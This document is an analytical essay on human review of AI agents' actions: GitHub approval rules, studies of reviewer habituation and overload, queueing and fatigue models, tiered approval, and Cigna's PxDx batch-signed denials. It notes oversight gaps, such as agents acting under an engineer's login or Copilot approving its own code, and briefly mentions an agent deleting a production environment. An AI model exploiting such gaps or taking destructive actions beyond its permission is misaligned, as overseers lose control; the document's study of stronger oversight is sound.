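When an agent runs on an engineer's login, the access system can't distinguish it from the engineer. The agent therefore has every permission in the engineer's active roles, whether or not the task needs them, and the log records its actions under the engineer's name. The engineer can switch off some roles before starting the agent, but giving the agent a separate, narrower role is better because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to switch roles off.

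Neither remedy settles who approves the agent's changes. As in Claude Code, the authorisation prompt goes to the engineer who set the task, which breaks separation of duties. Approving the change can feel like a real review because she did not write it, but the agent can't serve as the second party because it is only carrying out her request. The prompt is worth having, since she may well spot a mistake in the agent's work. But if she asked for the wrong thing or is in a hurry to finish, nobody else has a chance to notice.

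### How GitHub enforces a second approver

On GitHub, a service that hosts code, developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and then open a pull request to merge it into the main version. An administrator can protect the main branch by requiring a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an approval counts only if it comes from someone with permission to change the code. The administrator can also require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for particular files. A file called CODEOWNERS lists the owners, and GitHub shows a file's owner to anyone who views it.

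Suppose a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to fix a bug in the payments code. Copilot opens the pull request under its own name, but GitHub treats the developer as the requester. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer's approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else must approve. If the payments team owns the files and the administrator requires owner approval, one approval must come from that team.

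A developer might ask Copilot for another correction after a colleague has approved the pull request. An administrator can set GitHub to cancel approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw. A looser setting keeps the approvals but requires someone other than the person who made the last change to approve the latest version. GitHub recommends the stricter setting for anyone worried that unreviewed content could be added to an approved pull request.

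Code can also do harm before anyone merges it. Many projects have automated workflows that test each change, and these may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, GitHub does not run these workflows on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to allow it.

These protections have gaps. Most are optional, and administrators are exempt by default. If a reviewer requests changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection unless an administrator has restricted that power. Editing the CODEOWNERS file can change who must approve later work, so that file needs an owner too. Branch protection covers only changes that pass through the repository, where a project's code is stored. An agent with a production login can delete an environment without opening a pull request, so branch protection alone would not prevent a deletion like the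 one attributed to Kiro.

Since September 2026, the second approver can be an AI system. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let an approval from Copilot's review feature count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. An organisation that turns it on should find out whether Copilot can approve changes that Copilot wrote. If it can, and the branch requires only one approval, a developer could merge a change without anyone else seeing it. Limiting Copilot's approvals to low-risk files, such as documentation, would still require a person to approve changes to other files.

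### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

Another Amazon story, from March 2026, concerns whether the second approver should also be senior. The company's retail website had several outages early that month. The Financial Times then reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for the technology behind the store. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

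Amazon told Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a correction on its site, it also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, after an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Some outlets had already reported the sign-off rule as fact, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

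Press reports on internal documents complicate Amazon's account. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited a Financial Times report that a document for the company's weekly operations meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. She also cited a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

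According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the reported measures applied for 90 days to about 335 systems, such as ordering and payments. Engineers working on them had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. The approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing, not on the engineer's grade or use of AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's denial. Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misunderstood his email, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

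### What a senior approver would add and cost

Such a rule has some merit, whether or not Amazon considered it. Senior engineers have seen more systems fail, and they can refuse a colleague's change more easily than a new recruit can. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers also fixed far more hidden defects than beginners, though the gap may differ when they review someone else's change to a large system.

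The main drawback of requiring senior approval is the time it takes from senior engineers. If a team has three senior engineers and twelve junior and mid-level engineers who each open one pull request per working day, each senior engineer has four to review. At twenty minutes per review, that takes 80 minutes a day. If AI doubles the team's output, it takes 160 minutes, and the senior engineers either give up much of their own work or review faster. If only senior approvals count, junior engineers also have less reason to review each other's code, which is one of the ways they learn how a system works.

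Seniority is also only a rough guide to how well someone knows the code. A senior engineer from another team may know less about the payments system than the mid-level engineer who maintains it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open source projects, found that 67.5 per cent of the pull requests people produced with AI came from contributors who did not own the code. Projects approved such work from low-ownership contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from core members. Requiring approval from a code owner, whatever their grade, addresses this problem. Ownership seems the better criterion for most changes, and an organisation could reserve senior sign-off for systems where an outage would be very costly.

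### Approval rates among 400 reviewers

A second approver helps only if they keep checking. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of declining attention in public records of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub over about seven months in 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, a total of 11,429 reviews, and split each person's reviews into an early and a late period.

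Reviewers approved the code in 30.1 per cent of reviews in the early period and 36.8 per cent in the late one. Most other reviews were comments without a verdict. About half the reviewers approved more often in the late period, and 28 per cent less often. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That delay includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't show that people spent longer reading the code. Yu and colleagues suspect that backlogs grew.

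They also reported a larger rise of 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last. For this figure, they pooled all the reviews and ordered them by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already handled. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, while 52 people had 50 or more, so those 52 strongly affect the pooled figures, possibly more in some tenths than in others. If those reviewers had been more lenient from the start, the pooled rate could rise without anyone changing. The rise of 6.7 points is more reliable because it compares the same 400 people at two stages. It is still 6.1 points when each person counts equally, so a few prolific reviewers can't explain it. The 22 per cent fall in comments also comes from the pooled tenths, but a paired comparison of the early and late periods found a statistically significant fall too.

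Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose and ended up about ten points higher. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. But only 26 people reviewed enough of agents' work in both periods to compare each person's approval rates over time. The mix of human-written changes may also have shifted. If developers increasingly gave the easy tasks to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

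Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code got better, because the agents' makers updated them during 2025 and the study had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that if the reviewers' trust were justified, they would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before.

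Comments are a poor measure of inspection, which weakens that argument. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and reviews that approve a change probably contain fewer complaints than other reviews. Stronger evidence is that approval was more closely related to the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed than to the date. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should matter more. However, each reviewer's experience increases with time, and 17 reviews provide little data for separating the two effects.

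The results fit habituation but don't establish it. To do that, someone would have to know which changes were defective, as Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous when its testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of them. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person recheck long runs of approvals, which would be easy precautions under either explanation.

### Review capacity when output doubles

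The longer delays in that study may reflect a shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shortage at a mid-sized software company, using the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

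| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows roughly how the number of reviews changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by the end. The number with a human review rose from about 89 to about 211, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

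Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. These results count against the simple view that less review quickly leads to worse software.

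These results don't show that the missing reviews were useless, either. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the reviews that control merging have become lighter. Counts of reversals and quick fixes include problems that someone notices soon, but not a security hole that stays hidden for a year or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and may have applied the label more often to safer changes. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the problems people used to catch, but the study did not test how well they did this.

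AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end. The overload therefore seems to have reduced human review of all code, including code people wrote themselves. Pull requests that still got a human review with comments never returned to their earlier speed, and the company kept up by letting more work bypass those reviewers.

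The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other firms may see less strain. Evidence from public projects is mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can hold if many AI-generated changes get no review and the rest get slightly more than human-written code does.

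A few very productive people may account for much of the gap in human review between AI-written code and other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI software. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among people who now run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. A limit on how many unreviewed changes one person's agents can have open might therefore do more than a rule for everyone who uses AI.

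*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence in its survey and interviews that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with review volume. In the study, 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests, but many also spent time checking whether the AI's comments were valid.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Whether AI was used is a poor basis for that decision. At the company they studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026, so a rule requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes would have covered nearly everything junior engineers wrote. The rule would also have been hard to enforce because the labels and tool logs disagreed. Of 113 developers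 who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. It is more practical to decide by how much harm a change could do. A company can list the systems that handle payments or customer data, require a code owner's approval for changes to them, and let an automated reviewer approve spelling corrections in the documentation.

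## How many cases to send to a reviewer

A company that decides which cases skip human review also decides its reviewers' workload. Sending them more cases catches some harm that would otherwise be missed, but most of the extra cases are harmless, and each takes time and attention.

### Why most of the queue is harmless

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. An automated filter flags 90 per cent of the dangerous actions and 2 per cent of the safe ones for human review. The queue then holds 90 dangerous actions and 1,998 safe ones, so only 4.3 per cent of its 2,088 cases are dangerous. The other ten dangerous actions never reach a reviewer. At two minutes per case, reviewers need about 70 hours to read the queue, or 46 minutes for every dangerous action in it.

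More generally, if a share $p$ of actions is dangerous, and the filter flags a share $t$ of the dangerous actions and $f$ of the safe ones, the dangerous share of the queue is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

When dangerous actions are rare, the workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate $f$. A filter that flagged 99 per cent of dangerous actions would add nine cases to the queue, all of them dangerous. Cutting false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier, would reduce the queue to about 490 cases and the review time to about 16 hours.

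With a given filter, a company usually has to accept more false alarms to catch more harm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. When the filter was set to flag 5 per cent of legitimate applications, about 11 per cent of the queue was fraud. When it was set to flag 15 per cent of them, about 6 per cent of the queue was fraud.

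A company thinking of widening its trigger should look at the fraud rate among the added cases, because the average for the whole queue makes them seem more worthwhile than they are. If the overall fraud rate held in the test months, the wider setting would add roughly 10,000 cases for every 100,000 applications. About 260 of those would be fraud, or one in 39, compared with about one in 18 in the whole queue.

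### Why waiting times rise so steeply

If the 100,000 actions are one week's work, two reviewers on 35-hour weeks would fall badly behind, even though their combined hours equal the 70 hours of reading. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet hour on Monday to read a case that arrives on Tuesday.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer. If $\lambda$ cases arrive per hour on average and the reviewer can handle $\mu$ per hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision, including the review itself, is

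$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Arrivals per hour | Capacity per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 30 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 28.5 | 30 | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 28.5 | 60 | 47.5% | About 2 minutes |

Raising arrivals from 24 to 28.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average wait. At 30 or more, the queue and the average wait keep growing for as long as cases arrive at that rate.

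The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the reviewer takes no breaks and never speeds up or slows down. If every review took exactly two minutes, the 40 minutes would fall to about 21. If many agents finished their tasks at once, the wait would be longer. The exact minutes therefore matter little, but the wait also rises steeply near full capacity under much weaker assumptions.

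The last row of the table shows why a busy queue tempts reviewers to read less. A reviewer who spends one minute on each case instead of two cuts the wait from 40 minutes to about 2. Everyone waiting notices the shorter wait, but the details the reviewer no longer reads may not matter for months. Reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied similarly handled most of their extra load by approving more changes without comment.

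A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the wait to about 2.6 minutes with no change in reading time, but would cost another salary. A narrower trigger that reduced arrivals to 24 an hour would cut the wait to 10 minutes. Either way, reviewers need some idle time to keep the queue from backing up, though a manager may see a reviewer who is free for a fifth of the day as a waste of money.

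### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what happens if reviewers get less reliable as they work through the queue. In Turan's model, a reviewer who has reached case number $\ell$ stops a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle before tiring. Take $C = 25$. At the 25th case, the reviewer still catches every dangerous action. At the 45th, the chance is $1 - 0.02 \times 20$, or 60 per cent. By the 65th it has fallen to 20 per cent, where it stays.

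Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The system sends every action that scores above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the others run. A dangerous action can run either because the system never sent it to the reviewer or because a tired reviewer approved it. Turan varied the threshold to find the setting that let the least danger through.

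| Cases before the reviewer tires | Share sent at the best setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending about two thirds of the cases was safer than sending all of them. Each harmless case pushes every later case one place back in the queue. While the reviewer is tiring, each place back lowers reliability by two percentage points, so a long run of harmless cases can reduce safety more than a few extra catches improve it.

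No human reviewers took part in Turan's study. Turan assumed the fatigue, chose the numbers in the formula, and says that the result follows from that assumption. Turan also reports only moderate agreement among reviewers on which actions were risky, but these reviewers were three characters played by a language model. The pragmatic character called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. This difference shows how much the model's answers depend on its instructions, but it is little evidence of how far people would disagree.

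The two-thirds figure also doesn't show how much a real company should send, because Turan deliberately picked hard cases. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions either needed approval or should have been blocked. Danger is far rarer in a queue like the one at the start of this section, so sending two thirds of all actions would overwhelm the reviewer with harmless requests.

The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer takes the cases. If the reviewer took the riskiest first, adding a less risky one at the end would not affect the cases before it. Even a tired reviewer would catch a fifth of the danger in these last cases, so under Turan's formula sending every case could never be worse than sending fewer. This order would work for a batch of insurance claims but less well for live agents, because a reviewer can't hold the day's requests until the most dangerous one has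 arrived.

Human data support the model's prediction that reviewers get worse over a session more than they support its numbers. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but even at the start they stopped only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, a lower share than the reviewer in Turan's model stops when he is most tired. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and proposes a study that would fit the curve to real people. Until someone does that study, the model is a good reason to test whether sending fewer cases would improve review, but a company can't use it to decide how many to send.

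### Learning to defer

Turan's model draws on learning to defer, a branch of machine learning that studies when a system should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. The older and simpler method sends a person the cases the system is least confident about. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right.

The cases where the model is least confident aren't always the ones where review helps most. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two loan applications. On the first, the model has a 55 per cent chance of being right and the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance. On the second, the model has an 80 per cent chance and the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance. Sorting by confidence sends the reviewer the first application, which raises the chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points. Sending the second would raise it by 15, because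 the reviewer has information about that application that the model lacks.

Alves and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, extended this to a team with limited time. Their method, DeCCaF, trains one model to classify applications and another to predict which analysts will judge them correctly. For each batch, it then chooses the assignments that

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{a} \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\, A_{i,a}$$

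$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i A_{i,j} = H_j \ \text{for each analyst } j, \qquad \sum_a A_{i,a} = 1 \ \text{for each case } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about case $i$, and $a$ is an option for deciding it, either an automatic decision or a particular analyst. $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if the case gets that option and 0 otherwise. $H_j$ is the number of cases analyst $j$ can take in the batch. Without that limit, the method would choose the option most likely to be right for each case, even if that gave an excellent analyst too many cases to read. A company can change $H_j$ each day without retraining the models, for example when analysts take days off.

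In their main setting, Alves and colleagues weighted a missed fraud about 17.5 times as heavily as a wrongly rejected customer, and trained the models to weight errors accordingly. DeCCaF reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. However, the nine analysts were computer simulations. The model and each analyst received roughly a tenth of the flagged cases, so the experiment compared ways of sharing out a queue and did not test how long the queue should be.

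DeCCaF also treats an analyst as equally reliable at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let reliability change with the number of cases a person has handled. In their method, FALCON, the simulated person first warms up and then tires. After the peak, accuracy follows

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + \exp[k(\rho - \bar{\rho}L)]}$$

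where $\rho$ is the number of cases handled so far, $L$ the length of the session, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ the highest and lowest accuracy, and $k$ the steepness of the fall. The fall is fastest at $\bar{\rho}L$ cases. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, the person starts at 90 per cent accuracy and reaches nearly 100 per cent after five cases. Accuracy falls to 85 per cent after about 38 cases and ends close to 70 per cent.

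Every case that FALCON sends to the person raises $\rho$ by one, while a case the AI system handles leaves it unchanged. So the method has to weigh the benefit of asking now against having a more tired person later. It looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing who decides each case, that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_l \leq J_c(\pi) \leq d_u$$

$J_r$ measures expected accuracy over the session, and $J_c$ is the person's expected workload, which must stay between a lower limit $d_l$ and an upper limit $d_u$. During training, the method penalises policies that go outside these limits.

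On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same human workload, including with simulated people whose fatigue patterns it had not trained on. Splitting the work between the AI system and the person was also more accurate than giving all of it to either one. But the simulated person was as likely to misread an easy image as a hard one and could not recover during a session, whereas a real reviewer may make most of the extra errors on hard cases and may do much better after a break. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of fatigue with a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the typical load was 50, but one such case can't establish how accuracy changes as a reviewer tires.

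FALCON and DeCCaF both require the company to set the limits on human workload. Both also require data on how often people are right. This is feasible to collect for fraud, which usually comes to light eventually, but harder when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Turan limits the argument about tiring reviewers to judgements of that kind. Where the correct answer does become known, Turan recommends measuring how well the person and the system each predict it, and using whichever does better.

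### Sorting by stakes or by confidence

Most companies have no such estimates when they deploy an agent, so they need a simpler rule. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for agent developers, recommends sorting actions by their impact and by whether anyone can undo them. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the system notifies the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need approval first. Deleting the orders_2019 table would need approval even if the agent was almost certain that nobody used it.

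Sorting by confidence would let that deletion through and might stop something trivial instead. To compare the two approaches, let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $r$ the chance that a reviewer stops it, and $c$ the cost of the review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile when

$$p \times L \times r > c$$

Choosing cases for review by the agent's confidence alone can send a small refund to a reviewer and let a risky deletion through. Suppose a review costs $2. An agent proposes a $4 refund and is 60 per cent sure that the customer is entitled to it. The expected loss is $1.60, so even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved. The agent also proposes to delete a table and is 99 per cent sure that this is safe, but a mistake would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so even a reviewer who catches only one mistake in ten saves $200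 on average.

Fatigue changes this calculation because it lowers $r$. Turan treats letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as using up one review. If an action can only be dangerous or safe, a perfect reviewer is worth asking when the chance of danger exceeds 2 per cent. The threshold rises to 10 per cent for a reviewer who catches only a fifth of dangerous actions. The case for sending fewer actions to a reviewer is even stronger than these thresholds suggest, because they ignore delays, wrongly refused actions and the attention that each case takes from later ones.

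Confidence scores can also be inaccurate, and in high-stakes cases a small error matters. If actions that the agent rates as 99 per cent safe are only 95 per cent safe, the expected loss from the deletion is five times as high as the score implies. Tiers avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. AWS recommends writing them as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act.

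Tiers can still send far too many cases to reviewers. For example, a company that classes all emails as irreversible because they can't be unsent may end up asking people to approve thousands of routine messages. AWS recommends an automated check that filters out clear policy violations before a person sees them. This spares reviewers the easy refusals but leaves the harmless majority, so dangerous cases make up an even smaller share of what they read. The notify tier helps only if someone reads the message in time to undo the action. AWS also advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue and to provide a second reviewer or a safe default for when the first reviewer is unavailable.

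It makes sense to sort cases by stakes first. A person would always review the most damaging actions and never the trivial ones, and confidence would decide which of the rest to review. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests something similar for banks in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times. He lists customer impact, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as grounds for review. He also wants banks to measure whether each checkpoint catches real problems or only adds delay, although he accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary for audit even if reviewers rarely intervene.

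### What review costs

Pan supports his argument by citing the consulting firm McKinsey, which puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running an AI agent in banking. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a news agency report from October 2026, gives the same figure from a later McKinsey report. The figure also appears in McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which uses prices from July 2026.

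The original claim concerns only an agent that performs a customer service task in banking, where the fees for running the AI model account for another 20 to 25 per cent. McKinsey says those fees can be much higher for tasks such as writing code. The percentages leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If fixed costs were half of the total, oversight would account for only about 36 per cent of it. The article's text gives no sample or method, so the figure is better read as a consultancy's estimate than as a measurement of the banking industry.

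If oversight makes up roughly 72 per cent of variable costs and model fees 23 per cent, halving the cost of oversight would save about 36 per cent of variable costs, while halving the fees would save about 11 per cent. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. For new bank customers, it expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs. According to The Tribune, the later report also suggests checking samples instead of every output, but warns that in regulated banking this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

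An article in *McKinsey Quarterly* attributes about 60 per cent of the cost of an agent's task to refining answers, which includes checking, repairing and rechecking them. This figure covers a stage of the work, much of which software can do, so it can't be added to McKinsey's figure for human oversight or used in its place.

Oversight's share of the total bill may also fall if spending on model use grows while reviewers do the same work. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reported in November 2026 that banks' spending on model use could easily reach 20 per cent of their total labour costs.

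The cost of each harmful action that reviewers stop is a more useful measure for a company deciding how many cases to send. At $60 an hour, the 70 hours of review in the first example cost about $4,200. That is $46 for each dangerous action stopped if reviewers catch all 90 in the queue, and $464 if they catch only 9. Paying $464 may be worthwhile to prevent damage to a production database, but it is far too much to stop a $4 refund.

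## Physician sign-off on health insurance denials

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its own doctors, called a medical director, review a claim before the insurer denies it as not medically necessary. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, in 2023 that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. The insurer Cigna had therefore spent less by paying claims for cheap tests than by reviewing and denying them.

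Cigna lowered the cost of these denials with a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). A doctor still signed each one, so the right person formally held the power to refuse payment. The dispute is over whether the doctors reviewed anything before they signed.

### How PxDx worked

Drawing on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that would qualify each for payment. They said software compared incoming claims with the list, marked mismatches for denial and sent them to a medical director, who signed them in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

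Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Its letter called the test not medically necessary and carried a medical director's signature. Internal records showed that the same director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

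$$300{,}000 \times 1.2 \text{ seconds} = 360{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ hours}$$

That is less than three weeks' work for one person. Reading each claim for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 33 doctors working on nothing else for the two months. An average can hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but here there was little time for them. Spending five minutes on one claim in every 250 would have left no time for the other 249.

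PxDx matches claims against a list that people wrote. Its mistakes are therefore easier to predict than a learned model's, and a panel of doctors could check the whole list in advance. But with either kind of software, the doctor at the end of the queue gets a recommendation to deny, no evidence about the patient, and a button that accepts 50 recommendations at once. If anything, a learned model would need closer review, because nobody can read through its rules beforehand.

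### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied to ProPublica that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* summarises the fuller defence Cigna published in July 2023. According to Cigna, PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna automatically pays claims that have a correct code, so doctors and clinics get their money sooner. A physician reviews each of the other claims individually, and receives no more than 50 at a time. The provider can correct the code and resubmit, discuss the claim with the physician, or appeal.

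Cigna also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. It said that denials through PxDx make up less than 1 per cent of its claims, and that most affected patients pay nothing extra, especially if they used a provider in Cigna's network. According to the company, its physicians have no incentive to deny claims, and the savings benefit its members and customers. It added that the technology is over ten years old, involves no AI or algorithm, and resembles what other insurers and the federal Medicare agency use. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Cigna also quoted Alan Muney, the former executive who helped develop PxDx, in court. Muney had said that the system was meant to prevent claims for unneeded or even harmful care, and that it let Cigna cheaply identify the claims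 it had a right to deny.

Much of this fairly corrects the picture of a machine that withholds treatment. A wrong PxDx denial usually means an unexpected bill of a few hundred dollars at worst. The point about algorithms is weaker, because a rule that software applies to each claim is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense. The comparison with Medicare is also incomplete. According to ProPublica, Medicare and Medicaid automatically reject claims with the wrong code, but don't use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.

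That difference matters most when judging whether 1.2 seconds is long enough for a review. A second is enough to check whether a code is on a list, and the reviewer needn't be a doctor. If that was the only check, Cigna could have told van Terheyden that the code didn't match and invited his doctor to correct it. Instead, Cigna told him that the test was medically unnecessary, a judgement about a patient that nobody can make in a second without the patient's file.

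### The Kisting-Leung lawsuit

Cigna members sued in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that PxDx had denied their claims, although their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that the suit cites ProPublica's figures. The suit therefore does not independently confirm them.

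The US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the latest substantive ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), on 31 March 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly takes the allegations as true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the order doesn't establish how long Cigna's doctors spent reviewing claims.

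The court's ruling contains one finding based on evidence, which favored Cigna. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces its own letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this, so the court found that the system had not handled those three people's claims. Patients in similar cases also have difficulty proving that software handled their claims, because the insurer holds the records that would show this.

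Judge Dale Drozd sided with the patients on the meaning of the plan. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used PxDx to make the denials. Drozd rejected the argument that the plan's wording allows an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who average 1.2 seconds per request can't even oversee the algorithm.

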